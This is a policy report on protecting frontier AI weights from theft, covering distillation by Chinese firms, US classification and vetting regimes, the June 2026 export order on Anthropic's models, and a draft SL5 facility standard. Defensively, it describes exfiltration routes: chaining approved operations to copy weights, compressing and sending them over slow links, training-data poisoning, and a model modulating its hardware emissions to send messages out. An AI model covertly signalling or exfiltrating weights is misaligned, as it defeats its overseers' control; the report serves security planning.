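The authors worry that a large share of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, and that Chinese intelligence uses family and financial ties to recruit sources, including American citizens. Citizenship is weak evidence of whether someone will spy, since two of the Los Alamos spies, Hall and Seborer, were American. Thiergart agrees that the companies depend heavily on foreign staff but thinks many of them are irreplaceable. She would rather develop a faster form of vetting than do without them.

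### Distillation by six Chinese companies

Nobody has proved that a state stole frontier weights, but the American government says that Chinese companies have copied frontier abilities on a very large scale by asking the models questions. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published the government's fullest account in September, in a joint advisory on distillation. CISA helps defend American civilian networks.

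The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware. The companies wanted training examples of reasoning, programming, mathematics and the use of software tools. For instance, the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

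American developers do not offer their services in China, so the companies bought access through cloud providers and through resellers that strip out information about the user. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass requests on from permitted countries, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of programmers to share. When an American developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The agencies add that the companies checked the quality of the answers in case a developer was deliberately making them worse.

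Customers who distill a model are hard to tell apart from honest ones. Their billions of tokens are spread over millions of requests, at roughly a thousand tokens each, which is about the length of an ordinary answer. A developer therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. It loses paying customers if it blocks accounts too readily, but otherwise it keeps selling training data to its rivals. The agencies advise companies to share what they detect and to subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. The changed answers would also harm any honest customers suspected by mistake.

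Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. R1 had already come out in January 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but do not show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. The advisory is good evidence that distillation was widespread, but weaker evidence of how much it improved the models.

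Every new feature of a public product can open another way to copy a model's abilities. In October 2026 the security company Xint said it had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move a model's reasoning traces to another model, which could have made distillation cheaper (Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

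A lab without customers can avoid distillation by refusing outside queries. This advantage shrinks if the lab lets universities or foreign partners query its models remotely. It disappears if the lab's model is a copy of one that a company sells, because a distiller can buy access from the company.

### What companies stand to lose

Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights. A rival that stole a model could sell the same service without paying to train it, and a public theft would frighten customers and investors. Companies also have money and can act fast. Within weeks of its break-ins, Fireworks had hired outside investigators, replaced credentials and moved some training work to an isolated environment. It also switched off customers' self-service dataset uploads and downloads, according to 杨. OPM, by contrast, had declined to shut down any of its unauthorised systems.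 Fireworks still suffered a second intrusion on 24 October, while it was dealing with the first, when attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider (Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

A company's commercial incentive to protect its weights is limited because it bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a security measure costs *K*, including the money lost through slower research, and lowers the chance of theft by *d*. If a theft would do harm worth *L* to the company and *H* to everyone else, the measure is worthwhile for the company when *dL* is greater than *K*, and for society when *d*(*L* + *H*) is greater than *K*.

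Suppose, using invented numbers, that a security measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the measure is worth only $50 million to the company, which will not pay for it. If the theft would also do $9 billion of harm to others, the measure is worth $500 million to society as a whole.

The gap between *L* and *H* is widest for espionage. If a foreign service secretly used stolen weights to plan cyberattacks, the company might not lose any customers as a result, so *L* could be close to zero while *H* was enormous.

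Competition also raises *K*. A developer that makes researchers wait for approvals may fall behind one that does not. Thiergart thinks the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce the companies' productivity too much to be workable. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders understood the risk from spies but cared more about staying ahead. "They know they are going to get away with it," he said. He stressed that he was guessing at their motives and had no direct knowledge.

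A state lab would have different incentives, and some of them would be weaker.

| Situation | Company | Government safety lab |
|---|---|---|
| A rival sells a copy of the model | Loses revenue | Has no revenue to lose |
| A foreign service uses the weights in secret | Loses little commercially | Damages the national security it exists to protect, but its managers may never find out |
| Security slows the research | May lose customers to a faster competitor | Publishes later, and may end up studying outdated models |
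| The lab needs new equipment or specialists after a break-in | Can buy and hire at once | May have to wait for a budget and a purchasing process |
| Managers ignore warnings | May lose customers, if the customers find out | Face consequences only if someone outside the programme can impose them |

Governments can also change companies' incentives without building a lab. Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a set security level, and having intelligence agencies test their defences. Such rewards would make a security measure worthwhile for a company even when it mainly prevents harm to others. A rule that bound all frontier developers would also lower *K*, since none would fall behind the others by complying. Foreign competitors could still ignore it.

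## Choosing a classification regime and staff rules

Companies rely on employment contracts and trade secret law to stop staff from leaking. A government can also classify information, which means marking it as secret, showing it only to people it has investigated, and prosecuting those who disclose it. American law has several ways of doing this, and a lab's founders would have to choose among them before hiring anyone, because the stricter ones exclude many of the people the lab would want.

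### Four sets of rules

The lightest rules cover controlled unclassified information (CUI), which agencies must protect and which includes personal records and suppliers' trade secrets. National security classification has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A special access programme starts from one of those levels and adds a list of approved people, so a clearance alone does not grant access. Restricted Data is a separate category that Congress created in 1946 for nuclear secrets.

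| Regime | Who may see the weights | Where the lab may keep them | Main penalties for disclosure | Does present law reach AI weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUI | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, without a clearance | Protected unclassified systems, including contractors' | Mostly discipline or loss of a contract; up to a year in prison for a federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets | Yes, if they fit an existing category |
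| National security classification | People with a clearance whose work requires access | Classified networks in approved buildings | Up to ten years; life, or in a few cases death, for helping a foreign state | Yes for the government's own weights, no for a company's |
| Special access programme | Cleared people on an approved list | Separately approved rooms and systems | The same as for other classified information | Yes, on the same terms |
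| Restricted Data | People with a clearance for nuclear information whose work requires access | Systems approved for nuclear secrets | Up to ten years; life for intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Only if the weights contain nuclear secrets |

### Weights that a lab trains or borrows

A lab could immediately protect weights borrowed from a company as controlled unclassified information (CUI), because they are the company's trade secrets. For weights it trained itself, the lab would have to find another CUI category, because CUI covers only information that an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. CUI rules also allow the weights to be kept on an unclassified network, the kind from which intruders reached the FBI's surveillance records.

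Classification would keep the weights off such networks. The rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government. The order (ISOO, *Executive Order 13526*, 2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An authorised official must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must fall into a listed category, such as "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

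Weights that a state lab trained would easily meet the ownership condition. Whether they meet the damage condition depends on the model, because an official would struggle to describe the harm from losing a model that is no better than one anyone can download for free. Officials could still classify a model trained on public text, because the order lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if the whole reveals something that the parts do not. If the lab trained the model on classified documents, it would almost certainly have to classify the weights as well, since the model might reproduce their contents.

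The order also bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition and from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The second rule would cover much of a safety lab's theoretical work.

Weights borrowed from a company are harder to classify. The lab could classify versions it had altered, and perhaps its copy of the original. But the company's own copy would stay unclassified on servers run by people without clearances, so a spy who wanted the model would target those servers instead.

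A special access programme would suit a model valuable enough to attract OC5 operations. The order reserves these programmes for exceptional threats that normal access rules cannot meet. Unless the President says otherwise, only the heads of a few bodies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, and their deputies may create one. The Commerce Department is not one of these bodies, so a lab there, which the Federation of American Scientists has proposed, would need the President's permission for such a programme. Restricting access to a few people gives a foreign service fewer targets to recruit, but it also leaves fewer people who can notice that something is wrong, as with the CIA's self-run "mission" systems.

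### Secret from birth

Most information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who creates or owns it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* notes that the rule would apply even to an undergraduate who worked out a weapon design alone. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to disclose Restricted Data.

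In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public sources, but the government argued that he had put ideas together in a way nobody had published before. The judge reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar material.

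Zhang and Henderson think a model's weights could count as Restricted Data if users could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would count. A safety lab that removed a model's safeguards for testing could no longer rely on that argument. Its tests of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon might also produce Restricted Data, which staff without the right clearance could not lawfully read. A lab that plans such tests should agree with the Energy Department beforehand on who will run them and where the results will go.

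No agency has the legal power to classify private AI research unless it involves nuclear secrets. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to grant that power, and they suggest the nuclear statute as a model. Such a law could classify frontier weights regardless of who trained them, and so protect the company's copy as well as the lab's.

Such a law would probably protect weights better than research ideas, which are already harder to contain. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat algorithms, but probably not weights, as speech under the First Amendment. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The weaker legal protection for ideas matters less inside a state lab, where staff accept secrecy as a condition of the job.

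Slow rulemaking would be another problem. Under ordinary procedure, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days and a second review another 90. These steps can take up to eight months in total, not counting drafting, and free models might have caught up by then. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps.

A new statute should also let officials declassify information and, if necessary, classify it again. Restricted Data has no expiry date, while Executive Order 13526 normally sets one within ten years and allows up to 25. Those are long periods for a model that freely available models may overtake within a year. But officials who declassify something too early need a way to correct the mistake. FAS's *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data* explains that, until 2013, the law barred officials from returning information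 to the Restricted Data category once they had removed it.

### How Britain does it

British law depends less on who owns the information. The National Security Act 2023 allows a life sentence for obtaining or disclosing protected information for a purpose that the offender knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. Information can qualify as protected if someone restricts access to it for the sake of those interests, even if the government did not produce it. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign power is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A British company's weights could therefore have strong criminal protection without a state lab or a new statute. Prosecutors would still have to prove the foreign connection, which American prosecutors failed to do to the judge's satisfaction in the Google engineer's case.

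Officials who leak without helping a foreign power face much less. The Official Secrets Act 1989 sets a maximum of two years.

Britain is also more flexible about staff. Its vetting depends largely on how long applicants have lived in the country. They usually need about five years' residence for the level that covers Secret material and ten for regular access to Top Secret material, though some posts require British nationality. So a British lab could admit foreign researchers whom an American lab would have to refuse.

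### What a company cannot easily obtain

US government investigators can search intelligence records that private employers cannot see. Lying on the SF-86, the questionnaire used in these investigations, is a federal crime. Agencies may also use polygraph tests, which federal law bars most private employers from requiring, although the tests' accuracy is doubtful. Agencies may require US citizenship too. A private company that did so on its own initiative would risk breaking discrimination law, which generally allows a citizenship rule only where a law, an official order or a government contract requires it.

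The industry group drafting a standard for SL5 has tried to reproduce as much of this as it can. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Every employee fills in a "Private SF-86", which the company checks against sources it can lawfully use. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews the applicant and referees. Staff who handle weights are screened again every 13 months and accept limits on what they can do after leaving.

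The draft calls this the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of clearances and leaves open whether it is good enough. Frequent rescreening may catch new debts or a change in behaviour, but it will not reveal that a referee works for a foreign intelligence service if only the CIA knows that. A company would need the government's help to find out. The draft mentions classified contracts, information sharing and new legislation as ways of getting that help, none of which requires the state to own the weights.

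The same is true of counterintelligence support. A foreign service that approaches one researcher has often approached others, and the FBI can connect the attempts. The FBI can tell a company's security officers what it has learned if the government sponsors their clearances, as it already does for many contractors. A state lab inside a security agency would get this help routinely, while a company would depend on an agreement that either side could end.

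The difference in criminal penalties is clearest in actual sentences. Reality Winner was sentenced to five years and three months for leaking one classified report. Linwei Ding received less than a year for his much larger theft from Google. Two cases cannot establish an average, but an employee deciding whether to take a bribe would notice the difference. Even long sentences deter only people who expect to be caught, and the insiders at the NSA and the CIA acted despite them.

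### What clearances cost

AI Frontiers reports that government background checks can take months or even years. In late 2024, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, took an average of about eight months to complete the fastest 90% of new Top Secret cases. A researcher hired to study a new model might not get access to it until a better one has replaced it.

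Clearance delays also matter to companies. The SL5 task force wants them to be able to switch to the highest level of protection within six months of deciding to. If private vetting proves inadequate, they would have to start getting staff cleared well before that decision. Agencies can shorten the wait by granting interim access, but this lets in the people the government knows least about.

Citizenship rules would further shrink the pool of candidates. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, but that figure includes people who never left China, so it overstates how many candidates an American lab would lose. Someone born in China who has become an American citizen can get a clearance, though family abroad may slow the investigation. Foreign citizens cannot get a full clearance, but agencies may give foreign specialists limited access to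 information that the government would release to their home country. This could allow a British citizen to work on some projects but would exclude a Chinese citizen from nearly all of them.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models, because most work at AI companies does not require reading the full weights. A safety lab could exempt a smaller share of its staff, since it exists largely to give researchers white-box access.

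Pay is another obstacle. The main federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies advertise research salaries well above that and also offer shares. The national laboratories can pay more because their staff work for the contractors that run them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, doubted that pay was the only obstacle and said that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

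Researchers also build careers on published work, but in a classified lab, officials would review papers before release, and outsiders could not repeat experiments on secret weights. Mistakes, including security mistakes, would therefore last longer. The public can read what auditors found at OPM, but only part of the CIA's account of the Vault 7 theft.

### Could stricter hiring make theft more likely?

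A lab short of skilled people has trouble following its own rules. If two people must be present whenever anyone works with the weights, covering one post around the clock takes at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays or illness. A lab with six will make exceptions. An understaffed lab may also give each administrator wider powers, take longer to fix software flaws and bring in more contractors, all of which helped attackers or insiders in earlier cases.

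An example with invented numbers shows when clearances and a citizenship rule could do more harm than good. Suppose 100 people can reach the weights, each has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a year, and outsiders have a 5% chance of breaking in. If these risks are independent, the total chance of theft is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ × 0.95, or about 14%. If clearances halve the risk from each employee and the citizenship rule cuts the staff with access to 60, the risk from insiders falls from about 9.5% to 3%. But theft becomes more likely overall if the lab loses so many good engineers that the outsiders' chance rises above about 11%. That danger is greatest for a lab that excludes foreign citizens mainly from its security team, because that team is responsible for keeping outsiders out.

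History supports both sides of this argument. Klaus Fuchs was a foreign-born spy, but the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard led the effort to keep nuclear research out of the journals before the government imposed secrecy. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The missing papers alerted Flerov in the Soviet Union, but Szilard's judgement protected the project from Germany better than guards could have.

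Excluding researchers can also send their knowledge abroad. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, lost his clearance in 1950 because of alleged Communist ties. The United States let him go to China in 1955, where he went on to lead the missile programme. An AI researcher who moved abroad would likewise take the methods they had learned at a company or lab.

Loyal staff may also leak because they see no other way to report a danger. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a dissent channel in which a representative argues an employee's case without naming them. The channel must settle the complaint rather than just record it. This would do nothing about bribery, but it might have some effect on someone like Theodore Hall, who gave away secrets because he feared an American monopoly.

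### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use a company's AI models without owning or classifying them. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to require a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this requirement as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

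Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials were worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In its view, this method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later told members of Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported.

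The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and restored access for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

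Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a single company. It is doubtful that this power covers ordinary customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that the department had long advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued on similar grounds.

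The order had a stronger legal basis for employees who worked directly with the weights, since such access probably counts as releasing technology, according to Harvard Law Review. Even for these employees, officials could not rely on a standing rule. The Biden administration had put certain model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May.

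An order like this is a much quicker way to prevent theft than a clearance, but a much cruder one, because it sorts staff by nationality rather than by trustworthiness. Export law treats permanent residents as Americans, so the order excludes fewer foreign-born researchers than a clearance would. It would not have excluded Hall, Snowden or Schulte, who were all American citizens. The shutdown also left the NSA without a tool for testing its own networks.

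### Matching the rules to the model

A lab could classify its weights, lists of software flaws and records of successful attacks while leaving its theory and most of its published safety research open. Foreign researchers could then work on the open side, and only people who handled the secret material would have to wait for a clearance. The open side would still need good protection. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that AI work at the national laboratories often happens in less restricted spaces than weapons work, so an intruder in those spaces might learn about both AI and weapons work.

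How much stricter the rules should be depends partly on whether any lab can stop a superpower from stealing its weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this is implausible and recommends focusing instead on stopping terrorists and insiders who leak out of conviction. If that is right, a lab should not lose many of its best engineers for a slightly better chance of stopping China. It should still investigate and monitor the people with access to the weights, because those measures also work against insiders acting alone.

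| Regime | When to choose it | Main benefit | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUI | The model is no better than free ones, or the lab is waiting for classified space | The lab can hire quickly and from any country | No clearance investigation and weak penalties | Staff put valuable weights on a network that outsiders can reach |
| National security classification | The government's own model is several months ahead of free ones | Official vetting, separate networks and long sentences | Months of waiting and very few foreign citizens | Managers trust a clearance and stop watching the person who holds it |
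| Special access programme | A rival would make the model a top priority | The fewest people to recruit or bribe | Too few staff, and little outside criticism | The programme escapes the checks that apply to everyone else |
| New statute modelled on Restricted Data | Companies hold weights as dangerous as the government's | Covers every copy, whoever owns it | Years of legislation and lawsuits, and secrecy that may outlast its purpose | Weights stay locked up while the ideas behind them spread |
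| Export-control order on a company | Officials need to act within days and no secrecy law applies | Takes effect at once without state ownership | Shuts out trustworthy foreign staff and possibly all customers | A disloyal citizen keeps full access |

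## Building the facility and controlling access

Besides secrecy rules on who may see the weights, a lab needs a building and a network that keep everyone else out. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale. They wrote it for companies, but a state lab could follow it too. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that American agencies already use. It is meant to let frontier developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

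The draft's threat model is RAND's OC5 attacker, the equivalent of about 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. Its main case is a company whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. A safety lab whose model is only a few months ahead of freely available ones should expect OC4 operations and could omit some of the measures. It would have to decide early which to omit, because shielded walls and special chips are hard to add once the lab is running.

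### The building

Ordinary outer layers, such as fences, guarded entrances and controlled grounds, give guards time to notice an intruder. Inside them, every room with network access to the weights must meet an applicable part of the American rules for a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a room or building for handling highly classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with no gaps around pipes or cables. The room may have windows only if a safety code requires them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

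Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A server that runs all night is closer to the first case, so a lab at a remote site would probably need its own guards to meet the five-minute limit.

Computers also leak information through the radio waves they give off and the power they draw. Countermeasures against this kind of eavesdropping go by the code name TEMPEST. The draft requires shielded rooms, conditioned power supplies and equipment with no wireless parts. Racks that hold the weights need a second layer of shielding that cuts signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary its own hardware's emissions to send a message out, a reason for shielding that did not apply to older secret buildings. They have not settled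 whether every rack needs the full shielding.

A lab worried only about theft of the weights can follow fewer of the SCIF rules than one also worried about sabotage or stolen ideas. Soundproofing, for example, protects conversations about training methods, but terabytes of weights can't be stolen by listening to conversations.

### The network and the weight enclaves

The lab's network is air-gapped but may still link several sites. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Even several such devices may not make long-distance links safe against the most capable states.

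Data has to come in from outside, and it can carry an attack. For instance, someone might plant text that gives a model a hidden behaviour during training. New data waits in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review whatever the software flags. No known screening method reliably stops a sophisticated attacker. A lab that trains its own model has to import an enormous amount of text despite this weakness, while one that borrows a finished model imports much less but has to trust that nobody tampered with the model before delivery.

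The weight enclaves, inside the closed network, are the only places where systems may read the full weights. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. No two enclaves may connect directly, and anything too large for an enclave's capped link must travel on encrypted drives. This may rule out training one model across several sites, as large developers increasingly want to do. The restriction would hardly affect a lab that only studies finished models, since eight chips are enough to run Kimi K3. But to train a frontier model, a lab would need land, power and cooling for its whole cluster in one place.

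### Signed code and two-person control

An enclave runs only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. The chips themselves check the signature, so an intruder who has taken over the host computer still cannot start their own programs. Researchers may not write and run code interactively in an enclave, but they can experiment more freely in the rest of the closed network, where code runs in confined environments with no direct access to the weights.

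Even with signatures, an attacker may combine approved operations to do something that nobody approved. One operation might read a block of numbers, a second might reformat it, and a third might write it to a results file. Each is harmless alone, but repeating the sequence copies the weights. The draft suggests that the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or that the lab could merge them into larger programs that it has checked as a whole. It is still unclear whether either remedy works for training or for research that inspects a model's internals.

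Two authorised people must be present at all times in the protected rooms, and two must approve sensitive operations on the weights or their encryption keys. At least one of the approvers must hold the draft's highest level of private clearance. The lab can enforce two-person approval mathematically by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone. Split keys would have made it harder for Snowden to use passwords that colleagues had given him. They don't help if two people conspire, or if one approves whatever the other asks.

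### Hardware

The draft assumes that an attacker may already control the computer hosting an AI chip, so the chip must protect its own data. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, then encrypts the results before the host computer can read them. Chips also encrypt the traffic between them, prove their identity before exchanging data, and detect physical tampering, which may trigger them to erase the data they hold.

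No chip on sale in March 2026 did all of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on the host's processor for some of the isolation, and commercial chipmakers generally did not promise protection against someone with physical access. Manufacturers have to add such features before sending a design to the factory, so a lab must negotiate for them years ahead. A lab that opened in 2027 would be using chips designed without its requirements in mind.

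When the chips arrive, the lab tests a sample to confirm, for example, that they reject unsigned code. It also inspects critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. These inspections can find a swapped component, but a change made inside a chip during manufacture is much harder to detect and could bypass every other protection.

### Where the government's help matters

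A private company can follow most of the draft alone, but four parts work better with a government's help.

| Part | What a company can do alone | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Questionnaires, interviews and lawful private records | Intelligence records and formal clearances |
| Encryption between sites | Commercial devices validated to a US federal standard | Devices that the NSA has certified for classified traffic |
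| Components | Supplier checks, testing and inspection | Trusted manufacturing programmes for some parts |
| Approval of the building | Certification by its own head of security | Accreditation by officials who do not work for the lab |

A state lab would usually have this help from the start. A company could get much of it through a government contract, including, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, encryption devices and trusted manufacturing.

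Some protections are still being developed, so neither a government lab nor a company can obtain them yet. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists in industry, government and research which work mattered most. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the chip, came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Both are unfinished, although a government lab's orders might persuade manufacturers to hurry. The specialists' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Only a government can supply one, and it would protect companies' weights too.

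### How slowly can the weights leave?

Researchers can't learn anything from a weight enclave unless it sends data out, so the draft calls for a hardware limit on the data rate of the outgoing link. It doesn't specify a rate because that depends on the model's size and how long the lab wants a theft to take.

A thief who compresses a file of *S* bytes to a fraction *k* of its size and sends it over a link that carries *B* bits per second needs 8*kS*/*B* seconds. The table applies this formula to a two-terabyte file. The last column assumes six bytes per English word, including the space.

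| Limit on outgoing data | Time for the full 2 terabytes | Time if compressed to a quarter | Text the link can carry in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.8 trillion words |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 1.8 billion words |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 15 months | 180 million words |

If the lab stores each weight in sixteen bits, a thief could realistically compress the file to a quarter of its size by rounding the weights to four bits, and the model would still be useful. A file that already uses four bits per weight, like Kimi K3's, would not shrink nearly as far without damaging the model.

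With a limit of one megabit per second, a thief who compressed the weights would have them in 46 days, well before free models could be expected to catch up. At 100 kilobits per second, free models would probably catch up before the thief finished copying. A model much further ahead of the free ones would need a lower limit.

People could easily work within that limit. If 200 researchers each took 100,000 words out of the enclave every day, about the length of a novel, together they would use 11% of a link of 100 kilobits per second. The lab could cut the limit to 20 kilobits per second and still let all of that text through. At that rate, sending out the full file would take 25 years, and the compressed one more than six.

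AI agents would be more of a problem because they write faster than people read. At about four bytes per token, a link of 100 kilobits per second carries roughly 3,000 tokens per second, so sixty agents producing 50 tokens per second each would fill it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or combining results inside the enclave.

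The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. If a company sent its customers a trillion tokens a day, that would be about four terabytes of text, twice the size of the file in the example. The company could put a strict limit on the enclaves where it develops models, but not on the servers its customers use. A lab without customers can use the strict limit everywhere, which may be its largest technical advantage.

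The bandwidth limit must also cover every route by which data can leave the facility. A second link at the same speed would halve the time needed to copy the weights out, and a portable drive would bypass the limit entirely. The limit also doesn't protect research ideas, because someone could send a ten-page description of a training method in about two seconds at 100 kilobits per second.

### What safety researchers need

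A lab without customers can stay offline, but its researchers need unusually deep access to the model. Much of the work on whether a model is deceptive or has hidden aims is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Interpretability requires white-box access, so a safety lab cannot keep as many staff away from the weights as a company can.

The draft would put interpretability research inside the enclaves with training, where interactive coding is banned. This would seriously hamper interpretability researchers, who typically write a few lines of code, look at the result and change the code many times a day. If each change had to pass a security review, an afternoon's work could take weeks, and researchers would press for exemptions, as teams at the CIA did.

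Researchers cannot get around this by moving the internal data outside the enclave, because there is far too much of it. If a model has 100 layers and a researcher records 10,000 two-byte numbers at each layer, every token produces two megabytes of data. The record of a single 1,000-token text would take 4.4 hours to transfer at one megabit per second, and almost two days at 100 kilobits per second. Researchers therefore have to analyze the data inside the enclave and should export only their conclusions.

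Such records can also reveal the weights. Much of a model consists of grids of numbers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Someone who has enough examples of a grid's input and output lists can solve for the grid with ordinary algebra. This saves the thief little time, because the examples take up at least as much space as the grid. But a guard who searches outgoing files for weights might mistake the examples for research data and let them through.

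The following division of research tasks, which is not in the draft, suggests that researchers can do a good deal of safety work with restricted tools.

| Task | Access that is enough | What leaves the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities, or for ways round the safeguards | Questions and answers from a terminal outside the enclave | The model's answers |
| Testing whether retraining removes the safeguards | An approved training program, to which the researcher supplies examples | Scores and sample answers; the altered weights stay inside |
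| Checking answers for a known internal sign of deception | A fixed, signed measuring tool | One score per answer |
| Developing a new way to inspect models | Free coding on a downloadable model, then a signed version for the frontier model | Summaries and charts |
| Explaining strange behaviour that existing tools cannot explain | Full white-box access inside the enclave, with two people present | Written findings after a review |

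A lab could probably save the most time on the fourth row. Researchers could develop their tools on Kimi K3, whose weights are public, and bring only the finished versions to the enclave for signing. A method that works on one model may fail on another, so they would still have to fix some tools inside the enclave.

The more freely researchers can combine signed tools, the more the tools resemble a programming language, and the easier it is to build a forbidden program from permitted parts. Interpretability is especially awkward because its tools are meant to read a model's internals. A lab could allow flexible tools but limit their output to summaries of a small, fixed size, but researchers would then sometimes miss surprises they would have seen in the raw data.

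No restricted tool is enough for the last row. If the lab gives no one full access, it loses part of its reason for holding the weights, since a company could answer the government's questions through a terminal without giving it a copy. As a compromise, the lab can give full access to a small group who work in the enclave on problems that colleagues outside send them. It should then treat that group, not its whole staff, as the people able to steal the model.

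### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory has already received frontier weights and run them on a classified network. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. That May, OpenAI representatives arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026).

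Carrying the weights by hand avoided sending them over a network, as the SL5 draft later recommended for large transfers. It also concentrated the risk in a few objects and people during the journey.

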